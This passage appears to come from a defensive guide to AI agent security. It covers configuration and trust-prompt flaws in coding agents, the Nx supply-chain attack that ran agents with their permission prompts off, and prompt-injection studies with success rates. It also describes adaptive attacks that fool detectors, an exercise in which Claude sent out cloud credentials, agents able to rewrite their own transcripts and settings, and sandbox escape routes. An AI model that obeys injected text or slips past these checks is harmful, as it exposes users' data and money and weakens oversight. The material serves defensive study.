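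A GitHub researcher used the flaw to make the editor start another program before anyone could respond. Two outside researchers, Johann Rehberger and Markus Vervier, reported the same underlying problem. In Rehberger's case, the agent could turn on a setting that approves tool calls automatically.

GitHub describes two fixes. VS Code no longer lets the agent edit files outside the workspace, which protects the user's personal settings. The project's own settings file is inside the workspace, so VS Code also asks for confirmation before the agent edits sensitive files such as configuration. For Visual Studio 2022, a separate Microsoft product, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) lists versions from 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12 as vulnerable.

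The confirmation has a gap that Gemini CLI's file tool also had. VS Code's current guide warns that the confirmation does not guarantee protection against changes made by commands and other tools, and that modes that automatically approve actions can bypass it. An agent with a shell may therefore be able to change the same file without triggering the confirmation.

### Settings that arrive with a repository

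Teams often keep agent settings in the repository, where the project's code is stored, so that everyone's agent follows the same rules. Anyone who can get a change accepted can also change those settings, and anyone who downloads a stranger's project downloads its settings too. Several coding tools therefore show a trust prompt, which asks whether the user trusts the folder. The prompt protects the user only if it appears before the tool acts on the folder's settings.

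According to MITRE's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026), Claude Code versions before 2.1.53 read the permission mode from the settings files, including the repository's, before deciding whether to show the trust prompt. If the repository's file requested bypass mode, the program skipped the prompt when the user first opened the folder, so the user could end up in a permissive mode without being asked. The record classifies the flaw as CWE-807, reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision, and rates its severity at 7.7. Version 2.1.53 fixed it.

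Gemini CLI used to trust a folder automatically in headless mode, where nobody can answer a trust prompt. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of Google's advisory in a public vulnerability database, explains that the program then loaded the folder's settings and environment variables. Some teams run agents in this mode to review code from outsiders. An outsider could include environment variables that lead to code execution on the machine doing the review.

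The advisory covers a second flaw in a mode that runs Gemini CLI without approval prompts. A team could restrict the agent to a short list of shell commands, but this mode did not enforce the list, so an agent allowed to run only one harmless command could run any command. The advisory has the maximum severity score, 10.0, and Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists it as CVE-2026-12537.

Version 0.39.1 requires explicit trust in headless mode and applies the command list even when the prompts are off. As a result, automated pipelines that relied on automatic trust stop loading project settings until someone grants trust, and some workflows may fail silently because the list now blocks a command they need.

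A team grants trust by setting an environment variable in its pipeline. Google's advisory recommends this for trusted inputs, and also for untrusted inputs once the team has reviewed Google's guidance on hardening the workflow. A team that sets the variable only to get its pipeline working again, and skips the hardening, will still load strangers' settings.

*CVE-2025-61260*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a similar flaw in Codex CLI, which loaded a project's environment and configuration files without asking for confirmation. NVD lists version 0.23.0 as vulnerable, but TechNadu's *Codex CLI Flaw Allowed Silent Remote Code Execution Through Malicious Repository Configurations* reports that OpenAI fixed the problem in that version. It is safer to assume that 0.23.0 is still vulnerable.

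### What a resumed session brings back

A coding agent's harness saves a transcript of the conversation and loads it again when the user resumes the session. The transcript can have a similar effect to a settings file, because the model may act on a record that the user has already agreed to something.

Li and colleagues added a forged record to saved transcripts. When the record matched the transcript's format, each of the three products loaded it into the model's input as a user message in eight of eight runs. They ignored a record in the wrong format in six of six runs. So the products checked a record's format but not where it came from. The forged records contained harmless text, and these runs did not test whether the model would obey them.

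Forging a record requires write access to the user's files, so Li and colleagues do not regard it as an exploit in itself. But the agent may have that access. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt only because a filter rejected the form of the shell command, and the transcript itself was unprotected.

The permission mode did not carry over when a session resumed. Li and colleagues had expected from the documentation that it would, and they revised their analysis after the experiment. This is safer for someone who used bypass mode for one afternoon and resumes the session the next day. But a stricter mode presumably does not carry over either, so the resumed session's mode would depend on the command line or the settings file, and the agent may have been able to edit that file. In Claude Code, a scheduled task did survive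 the resumption, although it did not run in headless mode.

Other products restore some permissions. According to the VS Code guide, closing the window does not withdraw an approval given for "this session", and the approval can still apply when the user resumes the session. A user who approves a command on Monday, intending it only for that day's work, may find it still approved if they resume the session on Thursday.

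### The Nx compromise

Another program can also start an agent with its checks turned off. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software, on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) puts Nx's downloads at 4.6 million a week and calls the attack one of the first documented of its kind to abuse AI command-line tools.

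JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) reports that the malicious code ran immediately after installation. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports that the code looked for installed command-line agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and prompted them to help it search for files. According to the news site CyberInsider, the malware started these agents with options that skip permission prompts or trust all tools. It then uploaded stolen data to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts.

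Several security companies report that the malware tried to use agents with their protections off, so the evidence for this is fairly strong. It is less clear how much the agents contributed to the theft. JFrog describes their use as an attempt, and the short advisory text in GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025) says that the malicious code scanned files and collected credentials but doesn't mention agents.

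The options that skipped the prompts were documented features, so this case did not depend on a flaw in the agents. A permission prompt protects the user from the agent's mistakes. It was never likely to stop a hostile program already running under the user's account, since that program can read the user's files itself.

npm removed the affected versions about two hours after the last ones appeared, according to StepSecurity's timeline. It later required two-factor authentication from all Nx maintainers and disabled publishing with access tokens. These measures make another malicious release less likely, but they do not stop other programs from starting an agent without its permission prompts. An organisation could block this particular use by centrally prohibiting modes that skip these prompts, provided the agent enforces the prohibition.

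### Remedies and their limits

Administrators can manage some settings so that neither the user nor the agent can change them. Vaughan (2026), an independent blogger, describes three sources of such settings in Codex CLI: OpenAI's cloud service, a company's device-management software, and a file in a system folder. The cloud settings take precedence, so altering the system file cannot override them. Users without administrator rights also cannot change the device-management profile. Vaughan contrasts this with CVE-2026-35603, a flaw in a comparable system-file layer, and argues that no single file should be able to undermine the whole policy.

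Li and colleagues list read-only configuration among the protections that agents lack. They base this claim on analysis rather than an experiment, and it seems too strong for Codex CLI if Vaughan's account is right.

Managed settings restrict only the software that enforces them. According to the VS Code guide, Claude and Codex cannot enforce the controls that an organisation manages for Copilot, so VS Code disables both agents when those controls apply. If an administrator makes an exception, the agents run without the same restrictions. In Copilot, a policy that makes a tool ineligible for automatic approval may still let it run without a person confirming each call. Local approval and sandbox settings do not configure cloud sessions, which need separate controls.

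Making the settings file read-only stops the agent from changing it, but the protection must also cover settings files that do not exist yet. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* describes how Claude Code's sandbox protected one settings file but left another unprotected if it was missing at startup. Code inside the sandbox could create the missing file and add commands that would run outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code started. Version 2.1.2 fixed this.

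The protection also has to cover every other file that the product reads as configuration. Cursor, for example, could run commands from a Claude Code settings file without separate approval, even if an agent had created the file. Protecting only Cursor's own settings would not have prevented this. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) reports that version 3.0.0 fixed the flaw.

Trust prompts have a different weakness because the user answers once, but the project keeps changing. SecurityWeek reports a flaw in Cursor, CVE-2025-54136, that let an attacker replace an approved, harmless tool-server configuration with malicious commands without triggering a new warning. In VS Code, trusting a project also allows its configured tool servers to start without another prompt, and the guide tells users to review those files first, including changes made by other people. A program could ask again whenever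 the configuration changes, but a user who sees the same question after every update will soon stop reading it.

Safe defaults, such as Gemini CLI's current requirement for explicit trust, help people who never look at the settings. But people can turn these defaults off, and will have a reason to if the defaults stop their work.

The shop could avoid most of this by deleting `refund_checks` and testing its payment code with a dummy payment provider. If the team keeps the setting, the function should treat every value except an explicit "off" as "on", so that a missing or misspelt value leaves the check running. The live system should also not start if the value is "off". A customer, a sub-agent or a stray test configuration could not remove this startup check, though someone who can edit the live system's code could.

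## What does prompt injection add to a gap in coverage?

The shop's sub-agent pays an improper refund whenever a bad request reaches it. With honest customers this happens occasionally and by accident, and the cost depends on how many mistaken claims concern late parcels. Prompt injection can let an attacker deliberately route a bad request to the sub-agent. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. The text can arrive in the chat or in something the agent reads, such as a web page, an e-mail or a courier's note on an order.

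A dishonest customer may not need injection to find this gap, since anyone can complain about a late parcel. Injection helps when the main agent can see that the parcel came on time and would not normally hand the customer over. It also helps an attacker who isn't a customer and can only leave text where the agent will read it, because it lets them use the agent's permissions in the shop when they have none of their own.

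### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the same problem in a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler belonged to Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. To let the compiler record statistics about how people used the programming language, Tymshare gave it permission to write files in its own system directory, which also held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

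Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the user who ran it and some from Tymshare, and it could not tell the operating system which authority to use for a particular file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. A team can cause the same problem by adding a tool to an agent.

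The shop's sub-agent gets its task from a customer's messages and uses the shop's credential to pay. When it calls `pay`, the refund service receives a valid credential but no information about who wanted the refund.

In other applications, the attacker borrows the user's authority. Brauchler gives the example of an assistant that can look up the weather and buy products. A user asks for the forecast, and the weather service returns it along with a request to buy a large number of books. If the model complies, the purchase goes through on the user's account. One remedy in the talk is to route every operation through the user's own session. This would stop a customer from borrowing the shop's wider powers but would not stop the book order, because the user is allowed to buy books.

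Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A user would have passed the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not have passed one for the billing file without already holding it. The compiler would then have used its own capability to write statistics and the user's to write debugging output.

A language model cannot reliably keep two purposes apart in this way. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares prompts with database queries. Attackers used to slip commands into databases through form fields, but developers can now prevent this by sending the data separately from the commands, so that the database never interprets it as a command. A model has no equivalent separation. It predicts the next token (a word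 or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem. Capabilities would still limit the damage. If the sub-agent had authority to refund only one order, the worst a confused model could do is refund it.

### Paths that injected text can reach

According to David C, developers should assume that an injection can do whatever an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do. It can do no more than that. Khan (2026) points out in *Stop Means Stop* that injected text can influence which of a deployment's defined tools the agent uses, but cannot create a path that does not exist. If the shop removed the sub-agent's access to `pay`, text injected through a complaint could not restore it.

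This limit is reassuring for an agent with three narrow functions, but it means much less for one with a shell.

The shop's four callers differ in how far a customer's text can influence them.

| Caller | Can a customer's text steer a refund to it? | Runs `check_refund`? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat handler | Yes, its model reads the text | Yes |
| Sub-agent | Yes, if the main agent hands the customer over | No |
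| Retry worker | Not directly; it resends payments that failed because of a network error | Yes |
| Nightly batch job | No; it works from the warehouse's list of cancelled orders | Yes |

The batch job starts at a fixed time and contains no model, so a complaint can affect which orders the job refunds only by leading someone or something to change the list. If the shop gave its support agent a tool for cancelling orders, injected text could lead the agent to put an order on the list, and the job would refund it that night.

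An attacker could also use prompt injection if the shop replaced the job with an agent that read comments on the cancelled orders. Customers wouldn't chat with this agent, but Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an injection may work without any direct input from the user.

To find such routes, Brauchler recommends a table with the sources that feed a model along one side and the places that use its output along the other. The team then looks for sources an attacker can write to and traces them to outputs the attacker would want to control. In the shop, the cancellation list belongs among the outputs even though it moves no money itself, because a later program pays refunds from it.

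### Average and worst-case coverage

Suppose that improper refund requests arrive in equal numbers through the four callers. The chat handler, the retry worker and the batch job each use a detector that catches 95% of them, and the sub-agent uses none. The shop then stops

(0.95 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 0) / 4 = 0.7125,

or about 71% of improper requests. But an attacker who can steer every request to the sub-agent never meets the detector, and the shop stops none of that attacker's requests.

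In general, let *q*ᵢ be the share of improper requests that arrive through caller *i*, and let *c*ᵢ be the share of those that the shop stops. If the caller skips the check, or pays before the verdict arrives, *c*ᵢ is zero. For requests that arrive by accident, the shop's protection is the average weighted by traffic:

Σ *q*ᵢ*c*ᵢ.

For an attacker who can choose the caller, it is the smallest value among the callers within reach:

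min *c*ᵢ, over every caller *i* that the attacker can reach.

The two measures can rank the same repairs differently. In the table below, the attacker can reach the chat handler and the sub-agent.

| State of the shop | Average | Worst case for this attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-agent has no detector | 71% | 0% |
| Same gap, but the detectors catch 99% | 74% | 0% |
| All four callers have the 95% detector | 95% | 95% |
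| Only the batch job has no detector | 71% | 95% |

Buying a better detector raises the average slightly but does nothing against the attacker. The first and last rows have the same average, even though an attacker can freely reach the gap in the first and cannot reach the gap in the last. A team therefore cannot tell from the average alone whether its own gap is exposed to an attacker.

The minimum is pessimistic because it assumes that the attacker knows the weakest path and that the steering always works. If steering succeeds in a share *s* of attempts, and the other attempts spread out like ordinary traffic, the shop stops

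(1 − *s*) × average + *s* × minimum.

When *s* is one half, the original shop stops about 36% of improper requests. Attackers can also try again, which matters even when every caller has a detector. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the detector, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

### An injected support ticket

Khan measured how often injected text led real models to trigger a gap in the approval control of LangGraph, an open-source framework for building agents. When LangGraph paused one branch of the work for human approval, other actions in the same step still went ahead. A support agent processed a ticket containing an injected instruction to issue a refund. The model's plan was dangerous if it requested the refund in the same step as harmless lookups, because LangGraph could then pay the refund before anyone had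 approved it. Khan ran the same ticket 100 times on each of four models.

| Model | Runs that produced the dangerous plan | Refunds paid during the approval pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95 of 100 | 95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 of 100 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 100 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 |

All 121 dangerous plans led to a refund during the pause, so a person who then clicked "reject" was too late. When Khan repeated the runs with a separate gate that held each refund until someone decided, no refund went out in any of the 400 runs.

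The choice of model therefore affected how often the dangerous plan appeared, but not what the framework did with it. A model that rarely produces the plan offers some protection, but less than it seems if the attacker can send more tickets. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 7%, 20 independent tickets would have a 77% chance of producing the plan at least once. Gemini 3.5 Flash never produced it in 100 trials, which is encouraging, but the 95% Wilson interval still includes true rates of up to 3.7%.

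The injection's own contribution is harder to determine. Khan also gave the models ten tasks without injected text and counted how often they requested a consequential action alongside a harmless one. GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service work that Khan did not write, two models produced 71 batches containing consequential actions, none of which included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o's 95% looks like a large increase by comparison.

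However, the refund ticket was not one of the ten tasks, and the rates varied greatly between tasks. GPT-4o reached 75% on a clean-up task with no injection. A fair comparison would need the same ticket with the injected instruction removed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference between 4% and 7% is small enough to be chance.

The experiment also used one ticket on one framework, and Khan designed the gate that performed well. A real attacker could reword the ticket after each failure, so the low rates may understate the risk. The experiment does establish that a single piece of text can lead at least one model, GPT-4o, into an existing gap almost every time.

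### Detectors that run and are fooled

Once every caller in the shop runs the detector, the share of attacks caught in the worst case rises from zero to whatever share the detector catches. That share may be far below 95%, because an attacker can choose the wording of an attack as well as the caller it goes through.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested twelve defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get past a model's restrictions. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Earlier evaluations had mostly reused fixed collections of attacks or generic methods. The researchers instead adapted their attacks to each defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Four of the defences were detectors, and many of the texts that fooled them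 contained no obvious attempt to override the user. A detector could not catch these texts without also flagging more harmless text.

The automated attacks on detectors could use the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a shop's customer probably wouldn't see. But people in a competition with more than 500 participants also fooled the detectors, some of them with only limited feedback. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

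Even against fixed attacks, a detector's score on one benchmark may be a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen detectors, each set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. One, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of e-mails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which simulates the results that an agent's tools return. If the shop had chosen PIGuard for its BIPIA score but the shop's traffic resembled AgentDojo, the average in the calculation would be 1.6% instead of 71%.

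Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data, which explains much of the high score. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on inputs that resembled an agent's tool results, was the best detector on the two agent benchmarks, catching 82.2% and 100% of injections. So a team can do much better than PIGuard's 2.1% by testing detectors on the kind of text its agent reads. All these figures are upper bounds, since none of the attacks were tailored to the detector.

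The wording of a complaint cannot change the result of an exact check such as `check_refund`. David C likewise recommends using fixed rules to limit what a system can do, rather than relying on keeping malicious text away from the model. He also passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the shop's agent could not issue refunds, because it reads messages from customers, who cannot issue refunds themselves. A member of staff or a fixed program would have to issue them instead.

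### Injection on the public web

On 23 April 2026, Google published a study of prompt injections on public web pages. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of injections in Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. Most of the raw matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection, so a model classified the matches and people then reviewed the results.

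Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, or instructions for AI systems to stay away. Some website owners only wanted AI summaries to include useful context. Google also found a small number that aimed to steal data and several that tried to delete files on the reader's machine, but judged these crude and unlikely to work. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the category was small to begin with, so the rise may represent few pages. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

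In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, some 1.2 billion addresses. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages per million. Website operators had placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Only 220, or 1.8%, came from user comments and similar contributions, which are the closest match to a stranger's message in the shop's support system.

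Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections, in 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed the injected instruction in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The injections were already on the pages, and many were simple pranks or blocking messages, so the low rates are weak evidence of how models would respond to text written for a particular agent.

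Both studies probably undercount injections, because they searched for known phrases and would miss injections worded differently. Both also used Common Crawl, so their agreement that most injections are unsophisticated is weaker evidence than if their samples had been independent. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login, and it does not contain private inboxes, support tickets or order notes, where someone who wanted the shop's money would be more likely to put an injection.

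## How do operating systems and networks enforce a rule without the application's help?

So far the shop has depended on the sub-agent's developer to remember to call `check_refund`, and on a model to ignore instructions hidden in a complaint. The shop could instead block the sub-agent from connecting to the refund service, so that it couldn't send money even if the developer forgot the check or the model followed the hidden instructions. An operating system can block the connection from outside the application, because programs reach the network only through its kernel.

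### What the kernel controls

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware directly. An ordinary process can calculate and change its own memory without the kernel's help, but the processor does not let it operate the disk or the network card. To open a file, connect to another computer or start a second program, the process has to make a system call, a request that the kernel carries out or rejects with an error. This applies to a guarded tool, a tool that the developers forgot to guard and a script that the model just wrote.

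Checks at this level also examine the real file or connection instead of a description of it. Hegelich and colleagues point out that many serious failures in coding agents happen below the level of the tool call. A file path may look harmless in the call's arguments but lead elsewhere through a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another. Someone can also change the link between the check and the write. They therefore want the checks to happen where the system resolves paths, starts processes and opens connections.

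The kernel has little information about what a request means. It can determine which process is trying to connect and to which address, but not whether the connection carries a refund or whether the refund exceeds the purchase price. Some program still has to run `check_refund`, and the kernel can only prevent callers from bypassing it.

### Leaving one address open

On Linux, a network namespace gives a group of processes its own network interfaces and routes. A new namespace has only a loopback interface, which carries traffic between programs in that namespace, so a process there can reach a checking service in the same namespace but nothing outside it.

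A connection hook gives a similar result without a separate network. On Linux, an administrator can use eBPF to load small programs into the kernel and attach them to particular events, such as a process in a chosen group opening a connection. The program then rejects connections to any address except the one permitted.

Suppose the shop moves `check_refund` into a separate checking service, which passes a refund on to the refund service only if the check succeeds. Developers get a wrapper, a short function that sends each refund to the checking service. The sub-agent's developer forgets to use it and leaves the old line in place:

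```
refund_service.pay(order, amount)
```

If the wrapper is the only protection, this line connects to the refund service and the money goes out without an error, leaving the shop no better off than before.

If the kernel lets the sub-agent's process connect only to the checking service, the same line fails, with "Network is unreachable" in a namespace or "Operation not permitted" under an eBPF hook. The error appears in the log, no refund is paid, and a customer with a late parcel soon asks where it is. Khan describes the first set-up as failing open and the second as failing closed.

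The second set-up restricts only the processes that someone has placed in the namespace or the group, so a nightly batch job on another server keeps its open route until the shop confines it too. Because the support agent's model usually runs at an outside provider, the shop must also permit a second address or send the model's traffic through a service it controls. Khan avoided this problem when testing agent frameworks by using scripts in place of the model.

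### Files, local messages and shared memory

Network rules don't stop actions that stay on the machine. If the sub-agent can write to the file where the batch job reads cancelled orders, it can cause a refund without opening a connection. It could also pass a message to another local program or use memory they share.

Linux has two further mechanisms for these channels. A seccomp filter lists the system calls a process may make. It can forbid a whole type of operation but cannot tell one file path from another, so a tool that needs to save its own work may break. Landlock, available since Linux 5.13, sets rules for particular folders, so it can allow writing in one and refuse it elsewhere. Any program the process starts inherits both restrictions, and the process cannot remove them.

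Khan tried each of these mechanisms with SoundGate, the separate gate that held the refunds in the injected-ticket experiment, and arranged them as a ladder. The lowest two rungs rely on developers, and the kernel enforces the rest.

| Route to the check | What it caught or blocked in Khan's work | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrapper around each tool | Effects from tools that use it | Any tool that a developer forgot to wrap |
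| Linter (a program that searches the source code for direct calls) | Direct calls to functions on its list | Calls chosen while the program runs; code inside third-party packages |
| Loopback-only network namespace | An unwrapped tool's connection to the outside | Files, local messages, shared memory |
| eBPF connection hooks | Connections and single messages to any address except the gate's, over both versions of the internet protocol | Files, local messages, shared memory |
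| seccomp filter | A file write, a local socket and a shared-memory channel, all of which had worked without the filter | Whatever system calls the filter permits |
| Landlock rules | Writes to two places outside the tool's own folder | Reading; channels other than files |

The namespace test is the most substantial of these. Khan ran scripted workflows on five Python agent frameworks with SoundGate in place, first without confinement and then inside a loopback-only namespace. A violation was an action that went ahead although a control in the workflow should have stopped it. Inside the namespace, SoundGate still prevented every violation it had prevented without the confinement. The seccomp and Landlock tests are small demonstrations in which a stand-in tool tried two or three forbidden actions. They confirm that the mechanisms can be combined with a gate, but they don't test them against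 someone trying to break out. Khan excludes tools that gain higher privileges or exploit a bug in the kernel.

There is a smaller gap in io_uring, a Linux interface that lets programs submit operations in batches. On some kernels, connections made this way might not pass through the eBPF hooks, so Khan suggests using seccomp to forbid the interface. For deployment, Khan prefers the hooks where the kernel supports them and the namespace where full isolation is acceptable. Khan reserves the wrapper and linter alone for systems where neither is available.

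### Containers and virtual machines

A container combines several of these mechanisms. It gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, and usually applies a seccomp filter, but it shares the kernel with everything else on the machine. The sandboxes that coding agents place around individual commands also share the kernel. Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, warns that a kernel vulnerability could in theory let a process escape its sandbox.

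A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the software that simulates the hardware. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly enough for each agent to have its own. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that a dedicated virtual machine provides the strongest separation of the options it lists, but takes the most effort to set up.

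Stronger isolation doesn't help if the agent still has the access it needs to do harm. An agent in a virtual machine with open internet access and the payment provider's key can issue a bad refund as easily as one on an unconfined laptop. More generally, Anthropic says that an agent can leak whatever it can read if the set-up allows outbound traffic, and can damage the project if the project folder is writable.

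Isolation can also make an agent less reliable and harder to monitor, as Anthropic found with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine that could reach only the user's chosen folder and a settings folder. No program outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the user had no working agent, not even one that could explain the error. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company then moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers out, and now treats them like any other software the user has installed. Companies also complained that their security software could not inspect the inside of the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event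 logs afterwards, but concedes that this does not replace live monitoring.

### When a coding agent's sandbox is off

Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for shell commands. It uses Apple's Seatbelt framework on macOS and bubblewrap, a tool that sets up namespaces, on Linux. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder and a few other places. On Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no outside connection, so its traffic has to go through a proxy outside the sandbox that checks the requested host against a list.

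The sandbox addresses one weakness that Li and colleagues found, where an agent used the shell to get around a limit that only the file tool enforced. A sandboxed command and everything it starts remain under the operating system's rules, whatever language the agent chooses for its script. The sandbox also stops commands from rewriting Claude Code's own settings. On Linux, it protects settings files that do not exist yet by putting empty read-only files in their place while a command runs. CVE-2026-25725 arose because such missing files were unprotected.

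However, the documentation from Anthropic lists many ways for a command to end up outside the sandbox.

| Situation | What happens unless someone changes the settings |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody has turned the sandbox on | Commands run without it |
| The computer runs Windows without the Linux subsystem WSL2 | Commands run without it |
| A required package is missing | Commands run without it |
| A command fails inside the sandbox | The model may ask to run it again outside |
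| The command matches the user's list of exceptions | It runs outside |

The sandbox fails open by default when a package it needs is missing, so a developer who has turned it on may move to a new machine and work there without it. One setting makes Claude Code exit instead, and Anthropic suggests it for organisations that require the sandbox as a security measure.

Retrying a command outside the sandbox is riskier, because the model requests the retry and injected text can influence the model. In most interactive modes, the user sees a prompt or a second model reviews the command. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the command runs again without a prompt. An existing rule that approves the command also approves the retry, so a rule written only to avoid a prompt can also let the command run outside the sandbox. Bypass mode also lets sandboxed commands contact hosts that are not on the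 allowed list. Administrators can forbid both retries outside the sandbox and bypass mode.

Even when it works, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The file and web tools follow Claude Code's permission rules, and tool servers and hooks run with the user's full access. By default, sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including files with credentials. Anthropic therefore tells users to run the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime for unattended sessions that skip permission prompts. The runtime is in beta, but its defaults are safer. If its settings file is missing, it starts with no network access and very few writable folders. If the file is invalid, it does not start.

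Codex CLI's bypass mode and Copilot's default network setting leave similar gaps, so a user who knows only that a product has a sandbox can't tell much about what it will stop.

### Fewer prompts

Anthropic argues for sandboxing partly because people stop paying attention to approval prompts. Claude Code originally asked users for permission before most actions, and Anthropic's usage data showed that they approved about 93% of the prompts. The company concluded that users had stopped reading them carefully. This is plausible, but the figure alone does not establish it, because attentive users would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. Anthropic does not report how often users approve harmful requests, which would be a better test.

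Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) says that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, and the company's later account repeats the figure. Anthropic does not say how many people or sessions the figure covers, and its developers may work differently from its customers. The figure also doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

One of Anthropic's internal exercises is more informative here, though it is a single case. In February 2026, a researcher e-mailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included ordinary set-up steps, along with instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. It had little reason to refuse, since it was trained to follow its user and the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only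 limits on the environment would have worked, either keeping the file out of Claude's reach or blocking the connection.

It recommends restricting both file access and network access. A process with open network access can send out any secret it can read. If it has no network access but can write anywhere, it can alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox and use that program's connection.

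### Harmful traffic to a permitted address

A rule that limits where a process can send data does not limit what it sends there. Claude Cowork had to contact Anthropic's servers, so its network rules allowed them. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's documents to those servers using an attacker's account. The proxy let the files through because the address was on its list. Likewise, a sub-agent in the shop that is allowed to contact the checking service can send it any number of refund requests, so the shop depends on the service checking them correctly.

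Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, accept this limit but still want to enforce rules in the network. They draw on Ethane, an earlier system in which a central controller decided which machines could communicate and simple switches carried out its decisions. Ethane's designers held that a network policy works only if all traffic passes through the point that enforces it. Tran and colleagues would give every agent a companion process that intercepts its messages, and would keep the rules on a separate system that the agent cannot reach.

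Network engineers have traditionally objected to such designs on the grounds that a function belongs at the endpoints if it can only be complete there. A network device cannot determine what a message is for, whereas the agent might be able to. Tran and colleagues answer that the endpoint here is the agent, and an agent that strangers can manipulate cannot reliably block its own leaks. They would combine fixed rules about destinations with checks on whether a disclosure suits its purpose, so that medical details could go to a clinic but not to a restaurant-booking service. The fixed rules use well-tested technology, but the checks on purpose are much harder to specify. The paper presents only a design and reports no experiments.

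### Four failures that NVIDIA's testers kept finding

The NVIDIA AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, spent six months testing agents, most of them connected to a chat service. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, reports that the agents it managed to exploit usually had some of the same four faults:

- Anyone on the internal network could use the agent, even when it held one person's credentials.
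- The agent had tools that could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing limited its outbound connections.
- It could read passwords and access keys in plain text.

The second fault is hard to fix with a list of approved commands. Developers need agents to run tests and install packages, so the list will include the commands for both. But a test is a program, and a package can run code during installation, so an attacker who chooses the test or the package can run nearly anything. A second model that reviews commands also tends to approve these, because they look like routine work.

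The report describes how limits on outbound connections affected its testers. Without limits, they could open a direct connection to the agent's machine and work there themselves. Under strict limits, they had to do everything through the conversation, which was slower and less reliable, and they had to start again whenever the agent became suspicious. Even then, they sometimes persuaded the agent to print its credentials in the chat, which the network rules had to leave open.

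NVIDIA does not publish how many agents its team tested or how often each fault appeared, so its account cannot show how common the faults are. It also has a product to promote, since it recommends its own sandbox, OpenShell, alongside Docker's containers. Anthropic gives the same advice to restrict connections and isolate code, but it also sells agents and develops a sandbox, so neither company is disinterested.

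### Holding an effect until more is known

All the mechanisms so far allow or refuse an action as soon as it is attempted, which can be too early to tell whether the action is harmful. Suppose a coding agent follows a web guide for setting up a project, and the guide tells it to add a script that runs before every commit (a saved set of changes). Many legitimate projects use such scripts. This one will try to steal a private key, but it looks like the others when the agent adds it.

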